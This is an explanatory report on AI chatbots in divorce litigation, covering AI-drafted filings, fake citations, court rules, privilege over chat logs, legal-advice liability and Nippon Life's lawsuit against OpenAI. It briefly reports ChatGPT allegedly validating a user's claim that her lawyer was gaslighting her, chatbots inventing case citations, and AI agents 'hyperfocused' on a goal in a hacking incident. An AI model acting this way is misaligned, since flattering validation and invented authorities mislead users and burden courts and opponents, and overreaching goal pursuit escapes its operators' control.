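A spouse can't safely ignore even a silly motion, because the judge might grant it. In a March 2026 opinion that RumbergerKirk quotes, Judge Lott of the Fourth District explained that self-represented litigants can generate text so easily that "they can put in a lot of it", and that the opponent and the court then have to work out why something that sounds right is wrong. Lott thought this usually took more resources than handling a traditional appeal by someone without a lawyer.

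Suppose the wife in a divorce like the Florida one has a lawyer who charges US$300 an hour, the rate in the Texas sample agreement mentioned earlier. Reading each motion, checking its citations and telling her about it takes half an hour:

145 × 0.5 hours × US$300 = US$21,750

If one motion in five also needs a written response that takes three hours, the 29 responses add US$26,100. That brings the total to US$47,850, more than the US$40,000 used for a whole trial in the earlier settlement example. A judge who spent 15 minutes on each motion would need about 36 hours for all 145, while a husband who had a chatbot write each one in two minutes would need less than five. These times are assumptions, and a lawyer who recognized the same argument for the tenth time would work faster.

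If the wife has no lawyer either, she has to spend those hours checking citations herself, and she may have no access to a legal database. In *Juan Alberto Goya v. Rosa M. Hayashida* (Forst, 2025), a divorce appeal that Florida's Fourth District decided in August 2025, the husband had a lawyer he could pay to check the wife's citations, and the wife had no lawyer. A later Florida opinion on FindLaw lists the case as one of improper AI use by a self-represented litigant.

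How much an opponent must check the other side's citations is unsettled. In *Hessert v. Hessert*, the March decision mentioned above, Florida's Sixth District said that the opposing side should point out false citations in its response or by motion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) describes its author's initial view that there was little reason to track down every citation, since many support uncontroversial points. Pointing out false citations helps the court, but the other spouse has to pay for the extra work.

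Courts can order the person responsible for fake citations to pay costs. Bloomberg Law reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay US$59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their fake citations. A self-represented spouse may not have that much money. If the couple has little property left to divide, the person who wins an order for costs could be unable to collect anything.

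The only figure for the extra expense comes from employment law. Kristin White, who defends employers, estimated in Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that these cases cost 10% to 15% more than usual because the claimants demand larger settlements and file many motions. This is one lawyer's estimate, and White only suspects that most of the claimants use AI. The same increase would add US$4,000 to US$6,000 to the cost of a US$40,000 divorce trial. That is much less than in the 145-motion example, but few people file that many motions.

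Stenlund reports that some lawyers fear spouses will deliberately use AI to overload the other side with repeated, baseless filings. The resulting delay can benefit a spouse who is living in the house or paying too little support under a temporary order. But a frightened person who files whatever the chatbot suggests could file just as much without meaning any harm.

### Lawyers who file the same kind of document

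The Fourth District has been just as critical of a family lawyer. Jaclyn Soroka, who represented a spouse in a Broward County divorce, asked the trial judge to step aside for bias. When that failed, Soroka asked the appeals court to intervene, and it refused in September 2026. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the court as calling the motion "legally insufficient, frivolous, and untimely" and saying that such filings cause "delay, annoyance, and expense to the other side."

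The judges gave Soroka ten days to explain, without help from AI, why they should not impose sanctions. Soroka submitted an 82-page explanation. On October 21, the judges ruled that it missed the point and referred Soroka to the Florida Bar for possible discipline, as Colliander (2026) reports in *Domstol sågade advokatens "AI-skräp"* ("Court slammed lawyer's 'AI slop'").

Colliander describes one of the arguments, in which Soroka accused the trial judge of mockery for mispronouncing the name "Soroka" and cited misspellings in a rough, unofficial transcript as proof. The transcript misspelled that name nine times, but it also contained 61 misspellings of nine other people's names, including 24 for the guardian representing the child.

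A person could easily have made that argument without AI. According to Wilkins, Soroka told Law.com, "I do not use artificial intelligence to generate court filings." But the appeals court said in October that Soroka had avoided the question in the 82-page reply. Soroka admitted that a trial court filing contained a long false quotation from one of the appeals court's decisions, and blamed human error and time pressure. Before the referral, Soroka's office had pointed out that the September criticism expressly did not concern invented law or false citations.

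The judges seem to have inferred the use of AI mainly from the writing. Nobody has tested how well judges can do this, and Cordell & Cordell did not test its lawyers' ability to do it either. The referral was still open to a request for rehearing when Colliander wrote, and the Florida Bar is responsible for deciding what happens next. The complaint about length applies whether or not AI wrote the documents, since the other spouse's lawyer still had to read them.

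In *Fla. Atty Faces Possible Bar Referral For Citing Bogus Cases*, Arnold (2026) reported in April that an attorney's petition and reply in another Florida divorce had both cited nonexistent cases. The opinion appears to be *Rodriguez v. Rodriguez* (2026), in which Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal repeats its warning that it will watch for such citations from both lawyers and self-represented people.

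In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), an early Canadian example, a lawyer in a British Columbia parenting dispute cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge ordered the lawyer to personally pay costs for the extra work this caused the other side.

### Rules on AI-assisted filings

Courts have tried two main kinds of rule, one about the use of AI and one about the accuracy of the document. By spring 2026, at least eight of Florida's 20 judicial circuits had adopted rules about AI use, which required anyone filing a document prepared with generative AI to disclose that and certify that they had verified the contents. The circuit that covers Broward County also required them to name the program.

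Disclosure rules are difficult to enforce. The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* says courts lack a reliable way to detect AI text, so they can't easily tell whether someone who disclosed no AI use had in fact used it. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certification rule for lawyers and self-represented litigants but decided against it, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026).

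Florida has now switched to a rule about accuracy. The Florida Supreme Court, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), told local courts to stop requiring AI disclosure from June 15, when an amended statewide rule took effect. Everyone who signs a court document in Florida, with or without a lawyer, now represents four things by filing it:

- they have read it
- to the best of their knowledge, there are good grounds to support it
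- they are not filing it for delay
- the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited"

The fourth item is new. A judge who finds a false citation must give the signer notice and a chance to respond, and may then impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case. The judge doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot was involved, because a made-up case breaks the rule even if a person invented it.

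This is better than disclosure because anyone with access to the cases can check whether a citation is accurate. It covers invented cases, and also misdescribed ones if judges read "accurately cited" to include what the case decided. Checking with a second chatbot is not enough, because the Sixth District held in *Hessert* that filers cannot rely on AI to verify their citations.

However, the new item would not have stopped the 145 motions. To limit the number of filings, a court has to use the older promises about good grounds and delay, or an order like the one in *Avery* that restricts a particular person.

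Elsewhere, courts have put most of the responsibility on lawyers. In 2024, Ontario amended its civil rules to make lawyers certify that they are satisfied the authorities in a factum, a written legal argument, are authentic. This requirement does not itself apply to divorces, because family cases there have their own procedural rules. In England, the High Court warned lawyers in *Ayinde v Haringey*, a 2025 ruling on two cases outside family law, that they must check AI research against reliable sources and could face contempt proceedings for citing fake cases.

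A Melbourne family lawyer gave the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia a list of nonexistent cases in 2024. The Victorian regulator later barred him from running his own practice and required him to work under supervision. Self-represented people have fared better in that court. One who cited a nonexistent case there in January 2026 received only a warning, according to Charlotin's list.

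### People with valid claims

These rules could discourage people with a good case but no lawyer. The threat of contempt could easily frighten a parent who wants to change a support order, though it may not worry a lawyer with a research subscription. Florida's wording adds to the risk because the new promise about citations, unlike the promise about good grounds, is not limited to what the signer knows and believes, so even an honest mistake breaks it.

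A false citation is also weak evidence that the underlying case is bad. In *Shiloh Friend v. Carlos Serpa, Jr* (2025), heard by Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, neither side had a lawyer, and Serpa cited several cases that did not exist. He still won because the trial court's decision was right on the merits. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, advises businesses not to treat AI assistance or the lack of a lawyer as evidence that a claim has no merit. The advice is more persuasive because the firm's clients are usually the ones defending against such claims.

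There is also at least one prominent success. Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to help write his many motions, which his ex-wife had to answer, in a cross-border custody dispute that the two took as far as the US Supreme Court without lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that an order from Justice Sonia Sotomayor in December gave him a win. The order looked like a routine denial of an emergency motion, so it is weak evidence that ChatGPT's drafting was good, but it does show that a parent with an AI-assisted case can be on the winning side.

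Florida's Supreme Court accepts that AI tools "can be helpful" for research and drafting. It addresses the worry about deterrence mostly through the design of the rule, which lets people use a chatbot without disclosing it and explain an error before any penalty. In another decision that RumbergerKirk quotes, the Fourth District said that AI may assist but that the human author is responsible for the filing.

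Judges have often been lenient with first mistakes. Charlotin's entries for January 2026 include many warnings to self-represented litigants. In a federal case in Florida, a magistrate recommended no sanctions for a man who had tried to correct his citations and had dropped his case. In 2025, an Alberta court disregarded a self-represented party's fabricated citations and, Charlotin notes, imposed no costs. But people deciding whether to file may not know this, and nobody appears to have measured how many give up.

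An order that requires a lawyer's signature is much harsher, because it blocks good filings along with bad ones. The lawyer has to read each document and be willing to vouch for it. At US$300 an hour, two hours of review would cost a person with a single good motion US$600. The same review for 145 motions would cost US$87,000, which would discourage almost anyone from filing them. Perez describes the May ban as covering filings with the appeals court, so the man may still be able to file in the trial court himself.

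## Whether conversations with a chatbot stay private

Most of what people type into a chatbot during a divorce never goes into a court filing, but the other spouse's lawyer may still ask to see it. The user can refuse if legal privilege or work product protection covers the chat. The chatbot company's privacy policy does not give the user a right to refuse.

### Privacy policies, confidentiality and privilege

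In a privacy policy, a company states what data it collects and whom it may share the data with, but the policy cannot override a court order. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes how, in January, a federal court in New York upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed, to news organizations and others suing it over copyright. In April, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of an ex-boyfriend she feared, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

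Lawyers have a duty to keep their clients' affairs confidential. Accountants usually do too, but a court can generally still make them testify. Chatbot companies owe their users only the confidentiality that their own terms and data protection law require. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported in September on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that people at outside companies read conversations without users' consent.

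Legal privilege is a right to withhold a communication from the other side and the court even if it is relevant. Attorney-client privilege, which Canada calls solicitor-client privilege, applies if a communication meets three conditions:

- it is between a client and the client's lawyer
- they meant it to be confidential and kept it confidential
- its purpose was to obtain or give legal advice

Suppose the husband in the earlier example, whose building company made a $100,000 profit, emails his lawyer to ask whether the profit counts as income. That email is privileged. If he asks a chatbot instead, his question doesn't meet the first condition for privilege, because a chatbot is not a lawyer. The privilege for the email covers only what he asked, and he must still report the profit in his financial disclosure.

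Work product protection is a separate American rule for material that someone prepares for a lawsuit or because they expect one. It might cover a list of arguments that the husband drafts with a chatbot for a hearing, but probably not a conversation about whether to leave his wife. Many chats mix the two, which could be a problem in New York, where the rule covers only material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation." The other side can also overcome the protection by showing that it substantially needs the material and has no reasonable way to get the equivalent.

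### United States v. Heppner

Family law firms often base their warnings about chatbots on *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a decision of the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a business executive, with defrauding a public company's investors of more than $150 million. Heppner had lawyers and knew he was a target of the investigation. Without his lawyers suggesting it, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports outlining how he might defend himself. FBI agents who searched his home in November 2025 seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and prosecutors asked the court to rule that they could read them.

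Heppner's lawyers argued that he had put information from them into Claude, created the documents to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat attorney-client privilege. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and answers, train on them, and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

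Whether Heppner had used Claude to get legal advice was a closer question. Since no lawyer had told him to use it, Rakoff asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. The work product claim also failed. In Rakoff's view, that doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, but Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

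A trial judge's ruling in a criminal case does not bind any other court. Rakoff himself declined to follow a 2021 ruling from the same district that took a broader view of work product, and other judges may decline to follow his. State courts, which hear divorces, apply their own state's rules on privilege. They will probably agree that a chatbot is not a lawyer. They are less likely to follow the ruling on work product, because civil rules often protect material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer.

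### Rulings that protected a user's chats

Rakoff announced the decision in court on February 10, 2026. On the same day, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached nearly the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (Patti, 2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment lawsuit, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Patti held that a person without a lawyer can claim work product protection, and that Warner would lose it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. Patti reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons," so using ChatGPT did not forfeit the protection.

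Patti denied the defendants' request because they filed it after the deadline, and gave the work product reasoning only as an alternative ground, which makes the ruling weaker support for keeping chats private. In the same order, he required Warner to sign releases for her medical and mental-health records, which many people would consider more private than their chats.

The two judges differed partly on whether a chatbot is more like a word processor or another person. Rakoff thought that treating Claude as ordinary software would still hurt the privilege claim, because privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship." The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's result. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado replied that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's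 systems, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up their privacy.

Archie Morgan, who was also suing his former employer without a lawyer, kept work product protection for his use of AI. Judge Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, while the federal civil rule expressly covers a party's own preparation. The judge also reasoned that Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. But the judge ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had used with the employer's confidential information and barred him from putting more of that information into mainstream chatbots.

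Two state courts sided with users in June. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas judge privately reviewed ChatGPT conversations that a company had withheld, then ruled that a non-lawyer's chats can be work product. The next day, in *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), a New York trial judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented businessman's chats about the case.

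*Tate* is the most relevant of these rulings to a divorcing client who has a lawyer, because the company in that case also had lawyers. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) says that all four civil rulings distinguished *Heppner* because the defendant there had acted apart from his lawyers. However, *Warner* did not mention *Heppner*, and a client who consults ChatGPT without telling their divorce lawyer is also acting apart from their lawyer. *Tate* was only a short minute entry, and the judge ordered the company to hand over the pages that were not genuine work product.

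These rulings all come from trial-level judges, and none concerned a divorce, but they are enough to show that some family lawyers' warnings go too far. North Carolina lawyers argue in JD Supra's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You to Stop Using ChatGPT* that, on Rakoff's reasoning, every AI chat about a legal issue outside the lawyer-client relationship is "a potential exhibit waiting to be produced." A client preparing for a hearing can cite four civil rulings against that claim. The warning is much closer to the truth for chats unrelated to preparing a case.

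### How the rulings apply to four clients

The table assumes that each client used an ordinary consumer chatbot to prepare for a divorce case in the US.

| Client | On Rakoff's reasoning | On the reasoning of the civil rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a lawyer but asks on their own | No protection | Probably work product, with *Tate* as the main support |
| Uses the tool because their lawyer told them to | Possibly protected | Probably work product |
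| Pastes in their lawyer's letter | Loses privilege in what they pasted | Chat may be work product; privilege in the letter is at risk |
| Has no lawyer | Not decided, but probably no protection | Work product |

Rakoff wrote that an instruction from the lawyer might have made Claude comparable to a professional acting as the lawyer's agent. American courts already extend privilege to some accountants whom lawyers bring in to help them understand a client's finances. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats the passage as an invitation to lawyers. But *Careful! What You Tell ChatGPT During Divorce Could Be Used Against You*, from the New Jersey family firm Weinberger Law Group, cautions that the information must also stay confidential. If Rakoff is right about the privacy policy, a consumer account would fail that condition even if a lawyer gave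 the instruction. A lawyer who wants a client to use AI should therefore give the instruction in writing first, and pick a service whose contract forbids the provider from training on the data or disclosing it.

Pasting in the lawyer's letter, much as one user in JUSTICE's study did with an email, is the riskiest of the four. JD Supra's *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce?* gives the hypothetical example of a mother who, before a custody hearing, types in what her lawyer said about old allegations against her ex. Rakoff held that sharing a lawyer's information with Claude waives any privilege in it, and Akerman, an American law firm, warns that the waiver might extend to the earlier messages that led to the advice. Even *Warner*, the ruling most favorable to users, repeats the general rule that disclosing privileged information to a third party waives attorney-client privilege.

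The loss could be expensive. Suppose the husband's lawyer writes that he should open at $12,000 a year in support but that $18,000 would be a good settlement. If his wife's lawyer obtains that letter, she has no reason to accept less than $18,000. Asking his own lawyer to explain the letter would cost about C$200 at the rates used earlier, far less than an extra $6,000 a year. He could also ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar term without pasting in the advice.

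### Ontario and the rest of Canada

According to Blakes' *Prompts and Production* (2026), there was no reported Canadian case as of June 16, 2026 in which a court had ordered a party to produce chatbot conversations. In July, Canadian Lawyer's *AI, privilege and litigation strategy* still said the privilege dispute would inevitably reach Canadian courts. Ontario lawyers are therefore basing their predictions on older principles.

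Solicitor-client privilege in Canada would probably work much as Rakoff described. *Sharing Information With AI Agents*, from the Ontario firm Gluckstein, describes his ruling as consistent with Canadian common law. Mondaq's *Privilege in the GenAI World* adds that a court could treat pasting privileged text into a public chatbot as a waiver by the client. But Canadian judges may be slower to find an accidental waiver, because the Supreme Court of Canada treats this privilege as a fundamental legal right and more than a rule of evidence.

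Canada's nearest equivalent to work product protection is litigation privilege, which covers documents whose dominant purpose is preparing for litigation. Law360 Canada's *U.S. decision suggests using generative AI may endanger privilege* explains that litigation privilege serves the litigation process, while solicitor-client privilege protects a relationship. In *Blank v. Canada* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada said that litigation privilege can include an unrepresented litigant's communications with third parties, which is closer to Patti's approach than to Rakoff's. An Ontario parent without a lawyer who uses a chatbot to prepare for a court conference would have a good argument for keeping the chat private, but messages that only complain about the marriage would not meet the dominant-purpose test.

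A spouse may have to disclose a chatbot conversation to the other side if no privilege covers it. Ontario's civil rules define a document to include "data and information in electronic form", and both Blakes and the Ontario firm Thomson Rogers think this could cover chatbot logs. The province's separate family rules also let one spouse require the other to list relevant documents. Ontario is considering a change to its civil rules that would let a court demand the inputs behind any AI-generated evidence a party wants to use.

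### How chats reach the other spouse

The simplest formal way to obtain someone's chatbot conversations is to send that person a disclosure request. Subpoenaing the chatbot company is harder. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the federal Stored Communications Act may forbid providers to reveal users' messages in response to a civil subpoena, but users must still produce relevant records that they control. Deleting the history is risky. Destroying relevant records once a person expects a court case can lead to sanctions, and a court at one point ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT conversations regardless of users' privacy choices.

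Spouses can often read each other's chats without a court's help. They may share a laptop that stays logged in, or a paid account where each can see the other's questions. Someone planning to separate is safer using an account and a device that the other spouse cannot open. A spouse who breaks into a password-protected account may be committing a crime, and a judge may refuse to consider any chats found that way.

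Chat logs can be damaging because people explain their motives in them. Blakes describes a Delaware business case, *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, in which a chief executive had used AI to plan how to avoid a payment to the former owners of a company he had bought. The court treated the logs as evidence of bad faith. The same could happen to the husband if he asked a chatbot how long to leave the $100,000 in his company so that his wife's lawyer wouldn't count it. A judge might otherwise have believed that the company needed the money for equipment, but the husband's own messages would be evidence against that.

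In a custody dispute, prompts could reveal hostility to the other parent. Canada's Divorce Act requires judges to consider each parent's willingness to support the child's relationship with the other. A father who asked, "How do I get her to lose her temper in writing?" would have trouble explaining that at a hearing. But logs can also be misleading, because clients who use ChatGPT to soften their messages, as Jill Seiferth's do, leave a record of their angry drafts as well as the polite versions they sent. A fair judge should give more weight to the polite message, since the parent chose to send it.

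It is unclear how often any of this happens in divorces. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of 12 legal cases of all kinds in which chat histories had been used. That is very few compared with the number of people who use chatbots, although a count of known cases would miss logs that led to a quiet settlement. *AI chat history* (London, 2026) reports an influx of cases involving AI at one California firm, but does not give the number that depended on a chat log.

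Experts may also have to disclose their prompts. In December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported a federal judge's ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her to review were part of the basis for her opinions. If other courts follow that ruling, an accountant who uses AI to sort the building company's records before valuing the business may have to hand over the prompts.

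### Uploading the other spouse's documents

A divorcing spouse also has the other's tax returns, bank statements and perhaps medical records, and may want a chatbot to go through them. The privilege rulings do not permit that. *Tate* protected the company's analysis, but the company still had to say which of the documents disclosed in the case it had shared with ChatGPT (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026, *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*).

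If a family court restricts the use of AI tools on confidential material, a spouse could break the order just by letting an AI agent read a folder on their computer. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a December 2 ruling against Alan Tillman, who was defending himself without a lawyer in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. A protective order, which restricts how the parties use each other's confidential material, required written assurances before anyone submitted that material to an AI tool. Tillman kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive but let OpenAI's Codex read the folder. The judge held that this counted as submitting them, barred him from using AI on the material and made him pay Airbnb's expenses for the motion. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case.

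In England, publishing information from private court proceedings about a child can be contempt of court under section 12 of the Administration of Justice Act 1960, even if the court has made no special order. "Publishing" can include passing a document to one other person. Under the Family Procedure Rules, a parent may still show documents to a lawyer, and may share information with another person when necessary to get support or advice through a confidential discussion.

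No English court appears to have decided whether a chatbot fits the second exception. A parent could argue that they were seeking advice in confidence, but the exception refers to a person, and a conversation is harder to call confidential if the provider trains on it. Official guidance tells English judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world. The guidance does not bind parents, but a judge might take a similar view of a parent who had uploaded a social worker's report. Removing the names would not solve the problem, because section 12 protects the substance of the case. A parent can avoid the problem by asking a general question, such as what a social worker's report usually covers.

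In England, a spouse who receives the other's financial statement (Form E) may use it only for the case. Asking a chatbot to add up the pensions arguably falls within that purpose, but letting the provider train on the form does not. Ontario's family rules similarly restrict how a spouse can use evidence obtained through disclosure.

Couples who mediate exchange much of the same information. In February 2026, the Family Mediation Council, the standards body for family mediators in England and Wales, issued *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation*, which sets out nine principles for mediators who use AI. Mediators must have clients' consent to use a tool and to store their data. They should find out where the tool keeps the data and whether it trains on that data, and consider whether using the tool could make them look partial to one side. They must also check its output themselves.

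The guidance does not cover what the clients do. A husband could paste his wife's confidential settlement offer into ChatGPT during a break, even if the mediator had followed all nine principles. At the first session, a mediator could ask both spouses to agree on what they will and won't put into a chatbot.

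## Legal information, legal advice and responsibility for errors

Responsibility for a chatbot's wrong answer depends partly on an old distinction between legal information and legal advice. A mediator can ask spouses to agree on what they type into the chatbot, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for errors.

Legal information describes the law, for example that married couples in Ontario generally share the growth in their property. Legal advice is a recommendation about what a particular person should do, given the law. In most of North America, anyone may give legal information, but only a licensed professional, usually a lawyer, may give someone else legal advice. Giving advice without a licence is the unauthorized practice of law.

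The usual justification for distinguishing legal advice from legal information is that people can check a published rule for themselves but can rarely check an adviser's judgment about their own case. Advisers also learn their clients' secrets, so a licence comes with duties of confidentiality and loyalty.

The exact boundary between legal information and legal advice varies by jurisdiction. Ontario's Law Society Act covers conduct that applies "legal principles and legal judgment" to a person's circumstances or objectives. Illinois courts use a broader definition that includes "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law, as quoted by the insurer Nippon Life (2026) in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

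England reserves much less legal work for authorized people. The Legal Services Act 2007 restricts six activities to them, including conducting litigation and appearing in court, but not ordinary legal advice. An unqualified person can therefore charge for advice on a divorce settlement, as long as they don't pretend to be a solicitor.

### Divorce questions on either side of the line

In 1978, Florida's Supreme Court drew a line between legal information and legal advice on divorce in a case about Marilyn Brumbaugh, a secretary who prepared papers for people divorcing without lawyers. The court let her sell forms and type what customers had written, but not advise them on their options or help them decide what to write.

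The table applies a rule like Ontario's to the husband in the earlier example, who owns a building company.

| Question to the chatbot | Type of answer |
|---|---|
| What is spousal support? | Information |
| How do Canada's guidelines calculate it for a couple without children? | Information |
| I earn $90,000, my wife earns $40,000 and we were together for ten years. What is the range? | Unclear |
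| Will a judge count the $100,000 profit I left in my company? | Advice |
| My wife would accept $18,000 a year. Should I agree? | Advice |

It is unclear whether giving the husband a support range counts as legal advice, because the calculation is mostly arithmetic. Canada's Department of Justice has an online tool that looks up child support from a parent's income, and using it is not generally regarded as practising law. But the husband's range is correct only if $90,000 is his whole income for support purposes, and deciding that takes legal judgment.

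Legal information is even harder to separate from advice when a chatbot's answers draw on earlier parts of the conversation. The husband could look up in a book whether courts ever count company profits as income, and he would get only information. But if he asks a chatbot after telling it about his $100,000, the reply may add that a judge could well count that money, which is advice even though his question was general. Brumbaugh could follow the court's order by declining to discuss a customer's situation, but a chatbot could do so only by answering without most of what its users tell it.

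### Remedies after a wrong answer

Suppose a Toronto homeowner wants a marriage contract to protect the $150,000 at stake in the earlier example, but loses that amount because a clause is badly drafted.

If a lawyer drafted the clause, the homeowner can complain to the Law Society of Ontario, which can discipline the lawyer. To recover the money, the homeowner would normally have to sue for negligence and prove that a reasonably competent lawyer would have done better and that a proper clause would have saved the $150,000. Ontario lawyers in private practice must carry insurance, with a standard limit of C$1 million per claim, so there would probably be money to collect. The province's Solicitors Act also voids any term in a fee agreement that excuses the lawyer from liability for negligence.

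These remedies are slower and weaker than they sound. The client needs a second lawyer to sue the first. A client who merely got less than the lawyer predicted usually has no claim, because judges' discretion makes some wrong predictions inevitable.

If a chatbot drafted the clause, the homeowner has no professional regulator to complain to and must start with the company's terms of use. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, quotes OpenAI's terms as making users accept that they use its output at their "sole risk". The company's standard terms have also capped its total liability at US$100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone paying US$20 a month, the cap is

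12 × US$20 = US$240

A court might not enforce all of this. Ontario's consumer protection law requires paid consumer services to be of reasonably acceptable quality, and a company cannot contract out of that requirement. Courts have not yet decided whether a wrong legal answer breaches that standard, and the requirement may not protect users of free chatbots.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known Canadian decision on a chatbot's mistake, a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages because its website chatbot had misdescribed its bereavement fares. The decision is of only limited help to the homeowner, because Air Canada was answering questions about its own prices and had no terms like OpenAI's to rely on in the case.

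No court appears to have made an AI company compensate a user for bad legal advice. The nearest parallel is a medical case reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A divorcing client with a similar complaint would have to show that the chatbot's answer caused their loss, which is hard if they also consulted relatives and search engines, as most of the British chatbot users in JUSTICE's survey did.

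### The companies' terms and their chatbots' behavior

OpenAI's terms prohibit "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice," unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. The article says Google and Anthropic also use disclaimers to shift liability to users. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff relied on the disclaimer by Anthropic's Claude that it does not give legal advice.

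ChatGPT will generally answer the husband's question about the $18,000 offer, although OpenAI's rule might suggest otherwise. When the rule's wording attracted attention in late 2025, OpenAI said that it was not new and that "Model behavior remains unchanged", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson, also says that users can still ask for legal advice, and interprets the revision as an attempt to limit liability.

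The rule makes more sense as a restriction on people who give advice to others. It would stop someone from running a paid divorce service on ChatGPT with no lawyer involved, but a husband asking about his own support is only receiving advice.

Chatbots answer legal questions more freely than their disclaimers suggest. ChatGPT answered Sanford Ain's clients when they asked what a good settlement would be. Nippon's court papers reproduce a pleading, legal research and legal advice that the company says ChatGPT generated. Claude also answers personal questions about the law, which are a category in Anthropic's study of guidance conversations. Nobody appears to have measured how often each company's chatbot refuses a divorce question, or how often it tells the user to see a lawyer and then answers.

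### Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first major test of the unauthorized practice rules against a chatbot company comes from an insurance dispute. Graciela Dela Torre had a disability policy from the insurer Nippon through an employer, Nippon Express USA. Some reports wrongly describe Dela Torre as a former employee of the insurer. When the insurer stopped paying benefits, Dela Torre sued, then settled in January 2024 and gave up all further claims.

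A year later Dela Torre wanted to reopen the case, but the lawyer who had handled it replied that the settlement was final. Nippon Life alleges that Dela Torre uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether it was gaslighting, and that ChatGPT concluded it was. Dela Torre then fired the lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By Nippon's count, Dela Torre filed about 30 other documents in that case and more than 50 in a second one, at least one of which cited a case that doesn't exist.

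Nippon sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It makes three claims:

- OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement agreement.
- OpenAI aided an abuse of the court process.
- OpenAI practised law without a licence.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judge in those cases to deal with bad arguments. The case was still pending on October 9, when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reviewed it, and no later ruling seems to have been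 reported.

Nippon based its licensing claim on an older Illinois law about unlicensed persons, rather than the state's 1917 law banning corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* identifies the core question as whether the older law applies to the company behind the chatbot. The word "person" may not rule this out, since Illinois statutes often use it to include corporations. The judge would still have to decide whether OpenAI gives advice when its software answers, or only supplies a tool.

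Nippon's claim about the settlement looks weaker on its own account of the facts. On January 3, four days before the alleged conversation with ChatGPT, Dela Torre wrote to the lawyer about reopening the case. The chatbot may have strengthened an existing wish, but Nippon needs to show that OpenAI intentionally induced the breach. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is incapable of such intent. Nippon replies that the intent was OpenAI's, expressed in how it trained the model. It cites OpenAI's description of some of its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal in a hacking incident.

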